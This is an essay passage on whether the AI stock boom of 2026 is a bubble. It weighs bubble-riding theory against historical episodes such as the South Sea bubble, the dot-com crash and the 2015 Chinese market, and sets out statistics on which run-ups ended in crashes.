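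Nvidia also loses customers because of the rivalry with China. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring US licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American computing power there. Business Standard reports that members of Congress who favour a harder line on China were pressing for even stricter controls. They want Nvidia to sell less because they take the race as seriously as Novogratz said.

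A government that wants to win an AI race needs computing capacity, but it doesn't particularly need the companies building it to make money. During the Second World War, the United States taxed companies' excess profits at up to 95%. The new Texas Democrats have milder ideas that would also move money from builders to the public. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a data-centre sales-tax exemption whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

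Washington might rescue an AI industry it considered vital, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. A rescue also might not protect shareholders. The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis, and the factories kept running, but the old shares became worthless.

China's solar industry shows how a state can get the capacity it wants while investors lose money. Local governments and state banks supported so many factories that the price of panels fell by about half in 2023. The world installed a record number of panels in 2024, but LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) that year.

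### Cheap Chinese models

Something similar could happen to the price of AI. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models work, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Many cloud companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

Suppose an American lab sells a million tasks at $10 each and spends $4 on computing for each one. That leaves $6 million for training the next model. A slightly worse open-weight model then becomes available for $3 a task, and the lab cuts its price to $5 to keep its customers. It now makes $1 a task, so it must sell six times as many to earn the same $6 million. Chip makers benefit if it does, because the lab needs six times as much computing, but only as long as the lab can find someone to pay for it.

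Actual price gaps have been wider than in this example. In autumn 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.42 for a million tokens of output (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5, about 24 times as much. That October Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, for its customer-service agent because the model was good, "fast and cheap". Airbnb also used OpenAI's models, but less in its finished products. In November 2026 Sarvam, an Indian AI company, faced a backlash at home for offering Chinese models on its platform, according to a headline in Business Standard.

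Chinese competition alarmed investors on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value after DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model. The shares later recovered, and investors who bought Nvidia that evening did very well, because cheaper AI led people to use more of it.

American labs have also kept growing fast despite the competition, so evidently many customers are willing to pay extra for the best model. Competition threatens profits most in routine work such as customer service, where a model a few months behind may be good enough. As models improve, this becomes true of more work.

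## Why an investor might knowingly buy into a bubble

Novogratz was telling investors to buy something he thought was overpriced, even if nothing in profits, interest rates or politics was about to end the rally. Buying an overpriced asset is usually rational only for people who have reason to think they will sell before most others. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and trading records from several past bubbles show which investors managed to do this.

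### A bubble that pays no more than cash

In the simplest case, which Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described in 1982, everyone knows there is a bubble and that it has probability q of surviving each year. As Wang and Chen's example showed, a bubble that might vanish has to grow faster to keep investors in. If they can earn a return of r elsewhere, it must grow by a factor of (1 + r)/q in every year that it survives.

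If r is 5% and q is 0.8, the factor is 1.05/0.8, or 1.3125, so the bubble grows about 31% a year. The table tracks a bubble that starts at $100.

| Years | Value if the bubble survives | Chance that it survives | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $131 | 80% | $105 |
| 3 | $226 | 51% | $116 |
| 5 | $389 | 33% | $128 |
| 10 | $1,517 | 11% | $163 |

The averages are exactly what $100 would earn at 5% a year. The large gains in the second column only compensate the holder for the growing chance of ending up with nothing.

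Few shares are all bubble, so real share prices would swing less. If $60 of a $100 share is fundamental value and $40 is bubble, the share will be worth $63 after a year if the bubble bursts and $115.50 if it doesn't. The average is again $105.

In this model, nobody has a reason to prefer the bubble. Cash pays the same on average with no risk, so a cautious investor would choose cash. Investors who correctly believe that AI is a bubble and will probably last another year gain nothing from that belief if others share it and the price already reflects it. They gain only if their estimate of q is more accurate than the one reflected in the price. If the price reflects a 0.8 chance of survival, the bubble returns an average of 18% a year when the true chance is 0.9 and loses 8% when it is 0.7.

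The model does lend some support to Novogratz's idea that bubbles end spectacularly. According to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, Blanchard and Watson suggested that a bubble's chance of survival might depend on how long it had lasted or how far the price had moved from fundamental value. If that chance, q, falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as the bubble ages, the growth needed to keep investors in rises from 31% a year to 110%. The bubble would then rise faster and faster, but the steep last stretch would still pay only 5% on average, and many bubbles would burst before they reached it.

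Other theorists doubted that rational people could trade in a bubble. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that such speculation usually relies on inconsistent plans, because each buyer counts on selling to a later buyer and they can't all succeed. If everyone knows that a bubble will be over by Friday, nobody will pay the inflated price on Friday, so nobody should pay it on Thursday, and so on back to today. Tirole allowed exceptions, for example when traders start from different beliefs. Investors can profit from riding a bubble only if someone else is wrong about when it will end.

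### Waiting for other people to sell

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed how professional investors could profit from a bubble that all of them had recognised. In the paper's model, enthusiasts believe that a new technology has permanently raised growth, and they keep buying as the price rises. Rational professionals know that the enthusiasts are wrong. Together, the professionals own enough shares to bring the price down, but none can do so alone. The bubble develops in five steps.

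1. Good news makes the price grow at a rate g, which is higher than the return on cash, r. At first the growth is justified.
2. At a moment that nobody can observe, the price passes fundamental value. It keeps growing at the same rate because the enthusiasts keep buying.
3. The professionals notice the overpricing one after another. None of them knows how many others noticed earlier.
4. Each professional decides how long to keep holding.
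5. Once enough professionals have sold, the enthusiasts can't absorb any more shares and the price collapses. If that never happens, the bubble bursts on its own when it reaches a maximum size.

Suppose ten professionals notice a bubble, one each month, and it bursts once four of them have sold. Each waits eight months after noticing before selling. The first sells in month 9 and the fourth in month 12, when the price collapses. By then all ten have known about the bubble for at least two months. The four who sold got the high price. The other six were just as clever and knew as much about the company, but they took the full loss because they had noticed the bubble later and had no way of knowing that others had noticed it first.

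The professionals stay in because leaving early is expensive. If the price is growing by 30% a year while cash pays 5%, each month out of the market costs about 2% of the investment. If a crash would halve the price, a 4% chance of a crash that month also costs 2% on average. Below that risk it pays to stay, and above it, it pays to sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier's general rule is to sell when

h > (g – r)/β,

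where h is the crash risk per year and β is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. In the example the threshold is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 a year. Early in the bubble, when a crash would take only a tenth of the price, the threshold is 2.5 a year, or roughly 20% a month, so the professionals can tolerate far more risk.

This also answers the argument about Friday and Thursday. If the professionals expect others to sell in December, they will want to sell in November, and then in October. In a standard model, this reasoning continues until no bubble is left. In this model it stops partway, because the bubble would be smaller at an earlier date and so less dangerous to hold. If the professionals' opinions differ enough, their selling will never burst the bubble, but if they all notice it at the same moment, they will race to sell and it will burst immediately.

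Novogratz's advice fits this model better than it fits Blanchard and Watson's, but the model reveals a problem with his exit plan. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that a public event can bring down a bubble even if it carries little real news, because it lets everyone sell at once. The "symbolic" stock market listing he described in May would be such an event, as would a spike in Treasury yields or a simultaneous fall in shares and the dollar. Every professional investor can see those things within seconds, and only the first sellers get the old price, so a useful exit signal has to be one that few other people are watching.

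Someone who learned of the bubble from a speech in October 2026 also had reason to fear that most other investors had learned of it earlier. Dalio had been calling AI a bubble for almost a year, and central banks had been warning about it for months. But Dalio and Novogratz still disagreed sharply about the timing, and in the model that kind of disagreement sustains the bubble. In lecture slides, Brunnermeier described riding a bubble as a "delicate, difficult, dangerous" timing game.

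A speculator may also profit by buying first and drawing others in. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 how this could work when some investors buy whatever has just gone up. A rational trader who hears good news buys more than the news justifies, which pushes up the price and attracts these trend-followers. The trader then sells to them at a still higher price.

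### Why betting against a bubble can fail

Professionals who know that a share is overpriced could short it instead of buying it, but they often don't. Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 that this is because most professionals invest other people's money, and clients judge them by recent results.

Suppose a manager has $100 million from clients and shorts $50 million of a share that trades at $100 but is worth $50. The price climbs to $160. The fund has lost $30 million, and clients who can't tell bad luck from bad judgement withdraw half of what remains. The manager now has $35 million and owes shares worth $80 million, so the fund has to buy most of them back at $160, which pushes the price up further. Even if the share falls to $50 a few months later, the manager has lost the clients' money despite being right about its value. A manager who foresees this will bet only a little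 against the bubble.

Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. These limits explain why a bubble can survive when well-informed people know about it, but not why those people would buy, since a manager who is afraid to short an overpriced share can choose not to own it.

Even that can drive away a professional investor's clients, as the hedge fund manager Julian Robertson found in 1999. His firm, Tiger Management, sold almost all its technology shares that year because he thought the prices were irrational. In October Tiger raised the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but clients still took out about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds in the last three months of the year (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004, *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*). In March 2000, the month technology shares peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the firm.

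Many of Novogratz's listeners in Greenwich managed money for others, so, like Robertson, they could lose clients by staying out. Buying AI shares could be a sensible way to protect their businesses even if the expected return was poor. People investing their own savings need a better reason to buy, because they have no clients to lose.

### How much crash risk is too much

Whether that reason exists depends on the size of the possible gain, the size of the possible loss and the chance of each. Suppose an investor thinks that AI shares will either gain 30% or lose 50% over the next year, while cash pays 4.5%. If p is the chance of the loss, buying and holding cash pay the same on average when

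30(1 – p) – 50p = 4.5.

This gives p = 25.5/80, or about 32%. Buying is the better bet only if the chance of the loss is below that. An investor who thinks there will probably be no crash in the next year, and puts the chance of a gain at 60%, should still keep the cash because the chance of the loss is 40%.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Gain if the rally continues | Loss if it ends | Highest crash risk at which buying pays |
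|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 50% | 22% |
| 30% | 70% | 26% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 51% |

The last row could describe an investor who usually sells after a 20% fall instead of taking the full 50% loss in a crash. That investor can accept a 51% chance of a crash, so skill at selling raises the acceptable chance as much as doubling the possible gain does. The first row applies to an investor without that skill.

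The average return can also mislead someone who reinvests everything each year. Suppose the chance of the 50% loss is 25%, well below the 32% threshold. The average return is then 10% a year, more than twice what cash pays. But an investor who gets the typical result over four years, three gains and one loss, turns $100into $110, while cash would have made it $119. Lucky investors who get four gains in a row and end up with $286 pull up the average. For someone who reinvests everything and wants the best long-run growth, the threshold falls to about 23%. If the risk is between 23% and 32%, it makes sense to invest a smaller share.

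Novogratz gave no figure for p. Past run-ups give a rough idea of how often crashes follow, and an investor can pay for a put option to limit the loss, but they still have to estimate p for the coming year. If other investors have done this calculation correctly, the price will already have risen until buying is no better than holding cash, as Blanchard and Watson's model implies.

### The bank that rode the South Sea Bubble

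The best early evidence comes from the South Sea bubble of 1720. Shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the British government's debt, rose from about £130 in January to more than £900 in the summer, then fell to around £200 by December. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) studied day by day the trading of Hoare's Bank, a small and fairly new London bank. It concluded that the bank knew the shares were overpriced, bought them anyway and made about £28,000, a huge sum for a bank of its size.

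The case is valuable because the usual explanations for holding an overpriced share don't apply. The partners were trading for themselves, so they had no impatient clients to please, and Temin and Voth found that restrictions on short selling did not constrain them. They invested in the bubble because they expected other people's enthusiasm to continue. They seem to have understood the danger, since they were much more careful about lending against South Sea shares than the market price would have suggested.

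This evidence still comes from only one bank, whose ledgers survive because it prospered and stayed in business to this day. Studies of surviving ledgers tend to cover banks that did well. The Sword Blade Bank, which was closely tied to the South Sea Company, stopped paying its customers in September 1720.

The bookseller Thomas Guy sold his South Sea shares at an average of £420, about half the price they later reached. He still made a fortune, partly because he had bought them long before the bubble. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), he had paid less than a quarter of his average selling price, and he used much of the profit to found Guy's Hospital in London.

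Isaac Newton also recognised the bubble and sold early at a profit, but he couldn't stay out while other people got richer. In mid-June 1720, a few weeks after his last sale, he apparently bought back in at about double the price. Financial History reports that he kept buying until the end of August, just before the collapse. Abreu and Brunnermeier repeat Kindleberger's figures, in which Newton first made £3,500 and then lost £20,000.

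Borrowing made this kind of mistake worse. For *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, Fabio Braggion, Rik Frehen and Emiel Jerphanion collected every trade made in 1720 in the shares of three large British companies. They found that investors who had borrowed were more likely to buy after prices rose and sell after prices fell, the opposite of what investors do when they ride a bubble successfully.

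### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel looked for the same behaviour among 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. They could see which US shares the managers owned because large investors must report these holdings to the regulator every quarter. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998, so that the sample would not favour those who later did well. To identify the shares most likely to be overpriced, they took the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

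In the third quarter of 1999, the managers raised the proportion of technology shares in their portfolios from 16% to 29%, just before prices almost doubled. At the peak in March 2000, it was 31%, compared with 21% for the whole market. The reports leave out short positions, which could have cancelled this exposure, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also compared the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. They found no sign that the managers had hedged the exposure.

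The managers were still invested in technology when the crash came, but they were good at getting out of individual companies. They owned 0.54% of a typical technology company's shares in the quarter before the price peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and their stake kept shrinking as the price fell. They moved the money into technology shares that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings at the end of each quarter beat similar shares by about 4.5% over the next three months. They had no such success outside technology, which suggests that they were exploiting the bubble rather than showing a general skill at picking shares.

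These results support the idea that sophisticated investors can profit from a bubble they recognise, but less strongly than the 4.5% might suggest. Twelve quarters is a short period, and a result that large would occur by chance more than one time in twenty. The 4.5% also measures performance against similar shares, so a manager who lost 15% while other technology shares lost 20% would count as outperforming. The data end in December 2000, nearly two years before the crash ended.

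Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, had perhaps the best record of any manager in the study, but he still misjudged when the bubble would end. Early in 1999 he bet that internet shares would collapse, and later admitted that he had been "too early". He then reversed his position, and Soros's firm raised technology from less than 20% to about 60% of its stock portfolio in a single quarter. The fund recovered strongly as prices soared, but he held on too long and resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. In a 2015 speech he recalled buying $6 billion of technology shares near the top and losing $3 billion in six weeks.

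"We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," Druckenmiller said when he left, referring to what is normally the last inning of a baseball game. He had more experience of markets than almost anyone, a large research staff and no doubt that the shares were overpriced, yet he was a few weeks off in judging when the boom would end. Novogratz made the same kind of judgement in October 2026 when he said the AI boom was not spectacular enough to be ending.

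Still, it was safer for a professional investor to share everyone else's mistake than to oppose the bubble too early. Soros's firm rode the bubble, drew client money into its Quantum Fund while prices were rising, and survived the crash. Robertson's firm, Tiger, fought the bubble and had to close.

### Who paid for the winners' profits

Profits from good timing have to come from other investors. The best measurements of who loses come from China, where the Shanghai share index more than doubled in the year to June 2015 and then fell by over 40% in about ten weeks. *Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (Li An, Dong Lou and Donghui Shi, 2022) used official records of household share accounts from July 2014 to December 2015. It found that the largest 0.5% of accounts gained about 250 billion yuan (roughly $40 billion) from trading, while the smallest 85% lost about the same amount.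 This was about 30% of what each group had owned at the start. The difference between large and small accounts was about a tenth as large in calmer periods.

The richest households bought early in the boom and began selling soon after the peak. Smaller investors mostly bought late, and trying to time the bubble cost them heavily. The index finished 2015 about 70% higher than when the study began, so a small investor who bought at the start and held would have made good money.

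Inexperienced professionals made a similar mistake in America. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel compared mutual fund managers during the dot-com boom, using age as a rough measure of experience. Near the peak, younger managers had put more into technology shares than older managers with the same style of fund. The younger managers bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, while the older managers showed no such pattern. Savers made the damage worse by putting large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak.

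### Can small investors copy the winners?

A small investor who tried to follow the best hedge funds into AI shares and out again could learn of their trades too late. Large American investors still file the quarterly reports that Brunnermeier and Nagel used, and anyone can read them, but managers have 45 days after the end of each quarter to file. A bubble can lose a third of its value in that time, and Druckenmiller lost $3 billion in six weeks.

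Brunnermeier and Nagel also tested portfolios based on holdings that were a full quarter old, by which time most reports were public. Despite the delay, these portfolios beat similar technology shares during the dot-com boom by 2.7% a quarter before trading costs. With holdings two quarters old, the advantage had almost disappeared. An investor who waited for the reports and copied them could therefore have benefited from some of the managers' skill at choosing among technology shares. But the copied portfolio held about 320 companies, and it would have stayed invested in technology throughout the fall in prices, because the managers did.

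The reports are also incomplete, because they show most of what a fund owns but not the shares it has sold short. A fund that appears to be betting on Nvidia may be using its Nvidia shares to balance a bet against the rest of the industry. An investor who copies only the reported holdings could lose money when the fund makes a profit.

Small investors do have some advantages. They can sell everything in a few seconds without moving the price, which a fund with billions of dollars in one company can't do. They also have no clients who might withdraw money if they hold cash while others profit, so they can decide whether to buy based on profit alone. The Chinese figures suggest that few small investors use these advantages well, perhaps because, like Newton, they find it hard to stay out of a market that keeps rising.

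### Griffin's different reason to buy

Two weeks after the Greenwich speech, Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, gave a reason for owning AI shares that does not depend on selling before the bubble bursts. He told a conference in New York on 20 October that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. He added that major economic changes usually come with bubbles, and that the companies that survive are "the market leaders for decades to come", according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). His example was Amazon, whose shares he regretted selling after the dot-com crash.

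Griffin had reservations about AI. He said American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from it, and Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* reports that he saw them increasingly questioning what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't explicitly tell anyone to buy, but many long-term investors use the same argument to justify staying in.

Riding a bubble requires different skills from Novogratz's plan. A rider needs to sell at the right time and can ignore whether the company will exist in 2040, while a long-term holder needs to choose the right company and keep the shares even during a crash. Investors can easily confuse the two plans once they have money at stake. Someone who buys to ride the bubble and fails to sell in time may decide, after the price has halved, to become a long-term investor in a company they chose only because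 its price was rising. The bitcoin buyers of 2017 who eventually made eight times their money did so by holding for the long term, whether or not they had planned to.

Amazon supports Griffin's view, but it also shows how long an investor may have to hold through heavy losses. The shares fell 94%, from a close of about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in September 2001, and did not pass their old peak until October 2009. By the end of 2025, adjusted for a later share split, they were worth about 43 times the 1999 peak price. Someone who bought at that peak and held on therefore earned nearly 16% a year over 26 years, about twice the return on the S&P 500 including dividends. Griffin, one of the most successful investors alive, owned Amazon shares but did not keep them.

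Investors did not earn such returns on most of the companies they were excited about in 1999. The prices in the table are adjusted for share splits up to 2021 and exclude dividends.

| Company | Price at peak | Price at low | Fall | When the price passed the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $107 (December 1999) | $6 (September 2001) | 94% | October 2009 |
| Cisco | $80 (March 2000) | $8.60 (October 2002) | 89% | December 2025 |
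| Yahoo | $119 (January 2000) | $4 (September 2001) | 97% | Never |
| Pets.com | $14 (February 2000) | $0.19 (November 2000) | 99% | Never |

Pets.com, an online pet shop, closed nine months after it went public. Yahoo was the most visited website in the world for years after the crash, but it lost its lead in search to Google. It sold its main business to Verizon in 2017 for about $4.5 billion, a small fraction of its peak value.

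Cisco is the most awkward example for Griffin's argument. It survived the crash, as he said the strongest companies do, and was still the leading maker of network equipment a quarter of a century later, with much larger profits than in 2000. Yet its shares took more than 25 years to pass their old peak, because investors in 2000 had paid in advance for decades of success. A buyer can be right about which company will lead and still earn very little if the starting price is too high. Nvidia's much lower price-to-earnings ratio makes such a long wait less likely, provided its profits last.

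Investors could try to avoid picking a winner by buying many companies and relying on one success like Amazon to cover the losses. Suppose someone had put $1,000 into each of ten internet companies at the peak, and that nine became worthless while the tenth was Amazon. The $10,000 would have grown to about $43,000 by the end of 2025, compared with about $75,000 in the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested. To match the index, about one company in six would have had to do as well as Amazon.

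The future leaders might not be publicly traded during the bubble. Google did not list its shares until 2004, and Facebook was founded that year. In October 2026 Anthropic was still preparing to list, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that it might spend $750 billion on computing power over the next few years. Griffin said Anthropic would have to convince investors that its technology was essential in every industry. In January he had called AI garbage, in May he was depressed by how much it could do, and by October he was predicting a "golden era for entrepreneurs". With opinions changing that fast, few investors could have been confident about which companies would dominate in 2040.

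Griffin's words are at least as good an argument for waiting. The companies that survive a bubble are much easier to recognise after it bursts, and their shares are much cheaper. What one Amazon share cost at the peak would have bought almost 18 in September 2001. Waiting is also risky, because if the crash comes years later, or only after prices have doubled again, shares may never fall back to today's prices. But an investor who believes that AI is in a bubble, and that its survivors will lead for decades, does not have to own them before it bursts.

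## How bubbles end, and how investors try to protect themselves

Novogratz thought investors still had time because bubbles end spectacularly and AI was not yet spectacular enough. AI shares had indeed risen less steeply than prices did at the end of most famous bubbles. But some bubbles have ended without a steep final rise, so the lack of one did not mean the peak was far off.

### The last year before the peak

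The table shows how much prices rose in the year before four well-known peaks and how far they fell afterwards, ignoring dividends.

| Market | Peak | Rise in the year before | Fall from peak to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones (US shares) | September 1929 | 58% | 89%, by July 1932 |
| Nikkei 225 (Japanese shares) | December 1989 | 29% | 82%, by March 2009 |
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 | 110% | 78%, by October 2002 |
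| Bitcoin | December 2017 | about 2,400% | 84%, by December 2018 |

In the year to 6 October 2026, the Nasdaq Composite rose 20% and Nvidia rose about 28%. The Nasdaq rose more than 300% in the four years to March 2000, but only about 140% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the day of the speech. The hottest AI shares alone would show a larger rise, as internet shares alone would have in 2000.

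Japan is the exception. Its shares rose by about as much in their last year as Nvidia did in the year to October 2026, and then lost 39% in 1990 alone. By August 1992 the Nikkei was 63% below its peak. An investor who had waited for a last surge like the Nasdaq's would have held on through all of it. American shares gave even less warning in 2007. The S&P 500 rose 16% in the year before its October peak, the same as in the year to 6 October 2026, and then fell 57%. (The excess that time was mostly in housing and credit.)

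Novogratz may have been thinking more of visible folly than of how fast prices rose. Japan had plenty of folly in 1989, when its shares cost about 60 times profits and Tokyo land prices were absurd. But AI had some too. In May 2026 James Mackintosh, a Wall Street Journal columnist, told a conference panel that shares in the shoemaker Allbirds had risen sevenfold when it decided to move into AI, according to the Milken Institute's transcript, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found something similar in the dot-com boom, when shares in companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999 beat the market by about 74% in the ten days around the announcement. Some of those companies changed their names more than a year and a half before the Nasdaq peaked, so this kind of folly is also a poor guide to when a bubble will peak.

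Mackintosh also said that Kindleberger defined bubbles as "ones that popped". If people use the word only for booms that ended in a crash, bubbles end spectacularly by definition, and knowing that they do can't help anyone decide what to do during a boom.

Some overpriced shares never crash. Walmart cost about $69 a share at the end of 1999, roughly 55 times its yearly profit per share. Twelve years later it cost about $60, although profit per share had more than tripled. Shareholders had no single event to prompt them to sell, and the main loss for those who stayed was twelve years without a gain in the share price. US house prices had no final surge before they fell. They were rising by about 14% a year in 2005, but growth slowed to single digits before prices peaked in 2006 and then fell for more than five years.

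### What happened after 40 run-ups

A better test starts with booms that anyone could have identified at the time, whatever happened next. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) applies this test to 48 American industries between 1926 and 2014. It responds to Fama's complaint that nobody could identify bubbles beforehand.

They counted a run-up when an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from a high within two years of the run-up first meeting these conditions. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 crashed.

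They then repeated the count with other thresholds. Each row in the table includes the larger run-ups below it.

| Rise over two years, before and after subtracting the market's | Run-ups | Share that crashed | Average return above Treasury bills over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | +21% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | +11% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 0% |
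| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | –10% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | –30% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | –28% |

The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, unlike the chance of another large gain, which was only 18% after a 100% run-up.

Despite this, the average return after a 100% run-up matched the market's over the next two years. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42%, and the 19 that didn't gained 46%, so the losses and gains cancelled out. Even the industries that crashed usually rose first, by an average of 30% over six months. Computer software met the conditions in March 1999 and rose another 59% in 11 months. Anyone who sold then missed that gain, but by March 2001 the shares were 36% below the selling price.

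Fama was therefore right that a large rise alone doesn't predict unusually poor returns compared with other shares. But for someone choosing between AI shares and cash, the relevant comparison is with Treasury bills. After a 100% run-up, shares returned 10% less than bills over two years, whereas they ordinarily returned 21% more. With only 40 cases, the shortfall could easily be chance, but it isn't a reason to buy.

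The study's list of individual run-ups also helps to test whether bubbles have a last surge. All 21 industries that crashed had at least doubled by the time they met the study's conditions, but ten of them then rose by 11% or less, and four of those ten peaked in the month they met the conditions. An investor who noticed the boom and waited for a last surge would therefore have gained little more in nearly half the cases. Some of the 19 industries that didn't crash faded instead. Aircraft makers, for example, lost 8% in the two years after October 1939 and were never down by more than 27%.

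The crashes themselves were usually sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that could separate the run-ups that crashed from the rest. Several helped.

- Volatility had increased over the previous year.
- More companies had sold new shares. About 34% had increased their share count by at least 5% in a year, compared with 22% in the run-ups that didn't crash.
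- The rise had accelerated, with more of it coming in the second year.
- Younger companies had risen more than older ones.
- The whole market was expensive, with an average Shiller ratio of 25 instead of 19.

Heavy trading did not help distinguish the two groups, because it was common in both. Sales growth did not help either in the American data, which weakens the argument that AI companies' growing sales make a crash unlikely.

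These results come from few independent events. Four of the run-ups belonged to the dot-com boom. Testing eleven features is also likely to produce some false patterns, but Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and still found that several features predicted crashes. They found similar results in 107 run-ups abroad, half of which crashed. With the extra features, they could beat the market over two years or more, but not over one, because early warnings often came well before the peak.

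By October 2026 Nvidia, used here to represent AI, had risen by about 90% in two years, 54 percentage points more than the S&P 500's 36%. That would put it in the "at least 50%" row, where 20% of run-ups crashed within two years, though its chance of a crash should be higher because a single company's shares swing more than an industry's. Nvidia gained about 48% in the first year and 28% in the second, so its rise was not accelerating, and Novogratz's instinct was sound on that point. But the Shiller ratio was near 40, far above the average before the earlier crashes, which counts against his instinct.

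### Whole markets that doubled

Crashes look much rarer in studies of whole countries. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) studied yearly returns for more than 40 stock markets from 1900 to 2014, including some that wars and revolutions had destroyed. He found 72 cases of a market at least doubling in a year. Only three of them halved the next year (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994), while six doubled again. Five years after the boom, about 15% of the markets were below half their level at the end of the boom, and about 26% had at least doubled again.

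He also counted 460 cases in which a market doubled over three years, a looser definition that includes the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. About 10% of these markets had lost more than half their value five years later, compared with 6% of markets in general, and he concluded that not all booms are bad.

Goetzmann's figures are so much lower than 53% partly because a country's market contains many industries, which rarely all collapse together. He also measures losses from the price at which a boom qualifies, while Greenwood and colleagues measure them from the peak. Suppose prices stand at 100 when a boom qualifies, rise to 150 and fall to 85. Greenwood and colleagues would count a crash, since prices have dropped 43% from their high, but Goetzmann would record a loss of 15%. Even the dot-com crash might not count as a halving by his five-year measure, because the Nasdaq Composite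 fell 47%, from 4,069 at the end of 1999 to 2,175 at the end of 2004. His figures are reassuring for someone who buys a whole market and holds it for years, but they are of little use to an investor who buys AI shares and hopes to sell near the top.

His oldest example shows how long an investor might have to wait for prices to fall. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, doubled in 1602 and looked overpriced, because the dividend was only 1.5% of the price. They did not fall back to their old level until 1683.

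A newer study, *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026), counts how often a large three-year gain was followed within five years by another gain of the same size, and how often prices fell enough to erase the whole gain.

| Gain over three years | Cases | Same gain again within five years | Full reversal within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
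| At least 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| At least 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| At least 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that further booms are more common than reversals at every threshold, but the last row of their own count has ten reversals and seven further booms. A new three-year period starts every month, so the cases overlap, and the 65 doublings may come from a handful of historical booms.

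The S&P 500 rose about 81% in the three years to 6 October 2026, so the middle row fits best. In that row, another such gain and a full reversal were almost equally likely, but the most common result was neither.

The two groups of researchers disagree about whether a big run-up raises the chance of another boom as well as a crash. Greenwood and colleagues found that it raises only the chance of a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues, who looked at industries that had doubled in one year, found that both chances rise because these industries are volatile. If Goetzmann and colleagues are right, the chances of a large gain and a large loss are fairly balanced for someone who buys after a boom. The Greenwood finding makes buying then a worse bet, at least after the largest rises.

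### Symbolic deals and new shares

Novogratz's other way to recognise the end was a symbolic event. His examples look less convincing with dates attached.

AOL and Time Warner announced their merger on 10 January 2000. The Nasdaq rose another 25% before it peaked two months later. By the time the companies completed the deal, in January 2001, the index had lost about half its value. An investor using the merger as a signal to sell would have sold too early at the announcement and much too late at the completion.

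Hong Kong's handover on 1 July 1997 came closer to a market peak. The city's main share index rose about another 10% by early August, then lost 60% in a year. But Britain and China had chosen the date in 1984, so the handover can't have been a product of the boom. In Thailand, where the Asian crisis began the day after the handover, shares had already fallen about 70% from their January 1994 peak.

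It is easy to find a symbol of a market peak afterwards. Many histories of Japan's bubble mention that Mitsubishi Estate agreed to buy control of Rockefeller Center in New York in October 1989, two months before the Nikkei peaked. But a Japanese insurer had made an equally symbolic purchase in March 1987, when it paid a record $39.9 million for one of Van Gogh's sunflower paintings. Anyone who sold Japanese shares that month missed a rise of about 80% before the peak.

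Large IPOs are also an unreliable sign of a market top. Facebook's in 2012 was the largest yet by an American technology company, and the Nasdaq more than doubled over the next five years. Alibaba's in 2014 was then the largest in the world, and the Nasdaq gained nearly 80% over the next five years. In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a June listing for SpaceX at about 95%, according to Webull. The main American share indices were still setting records in October.

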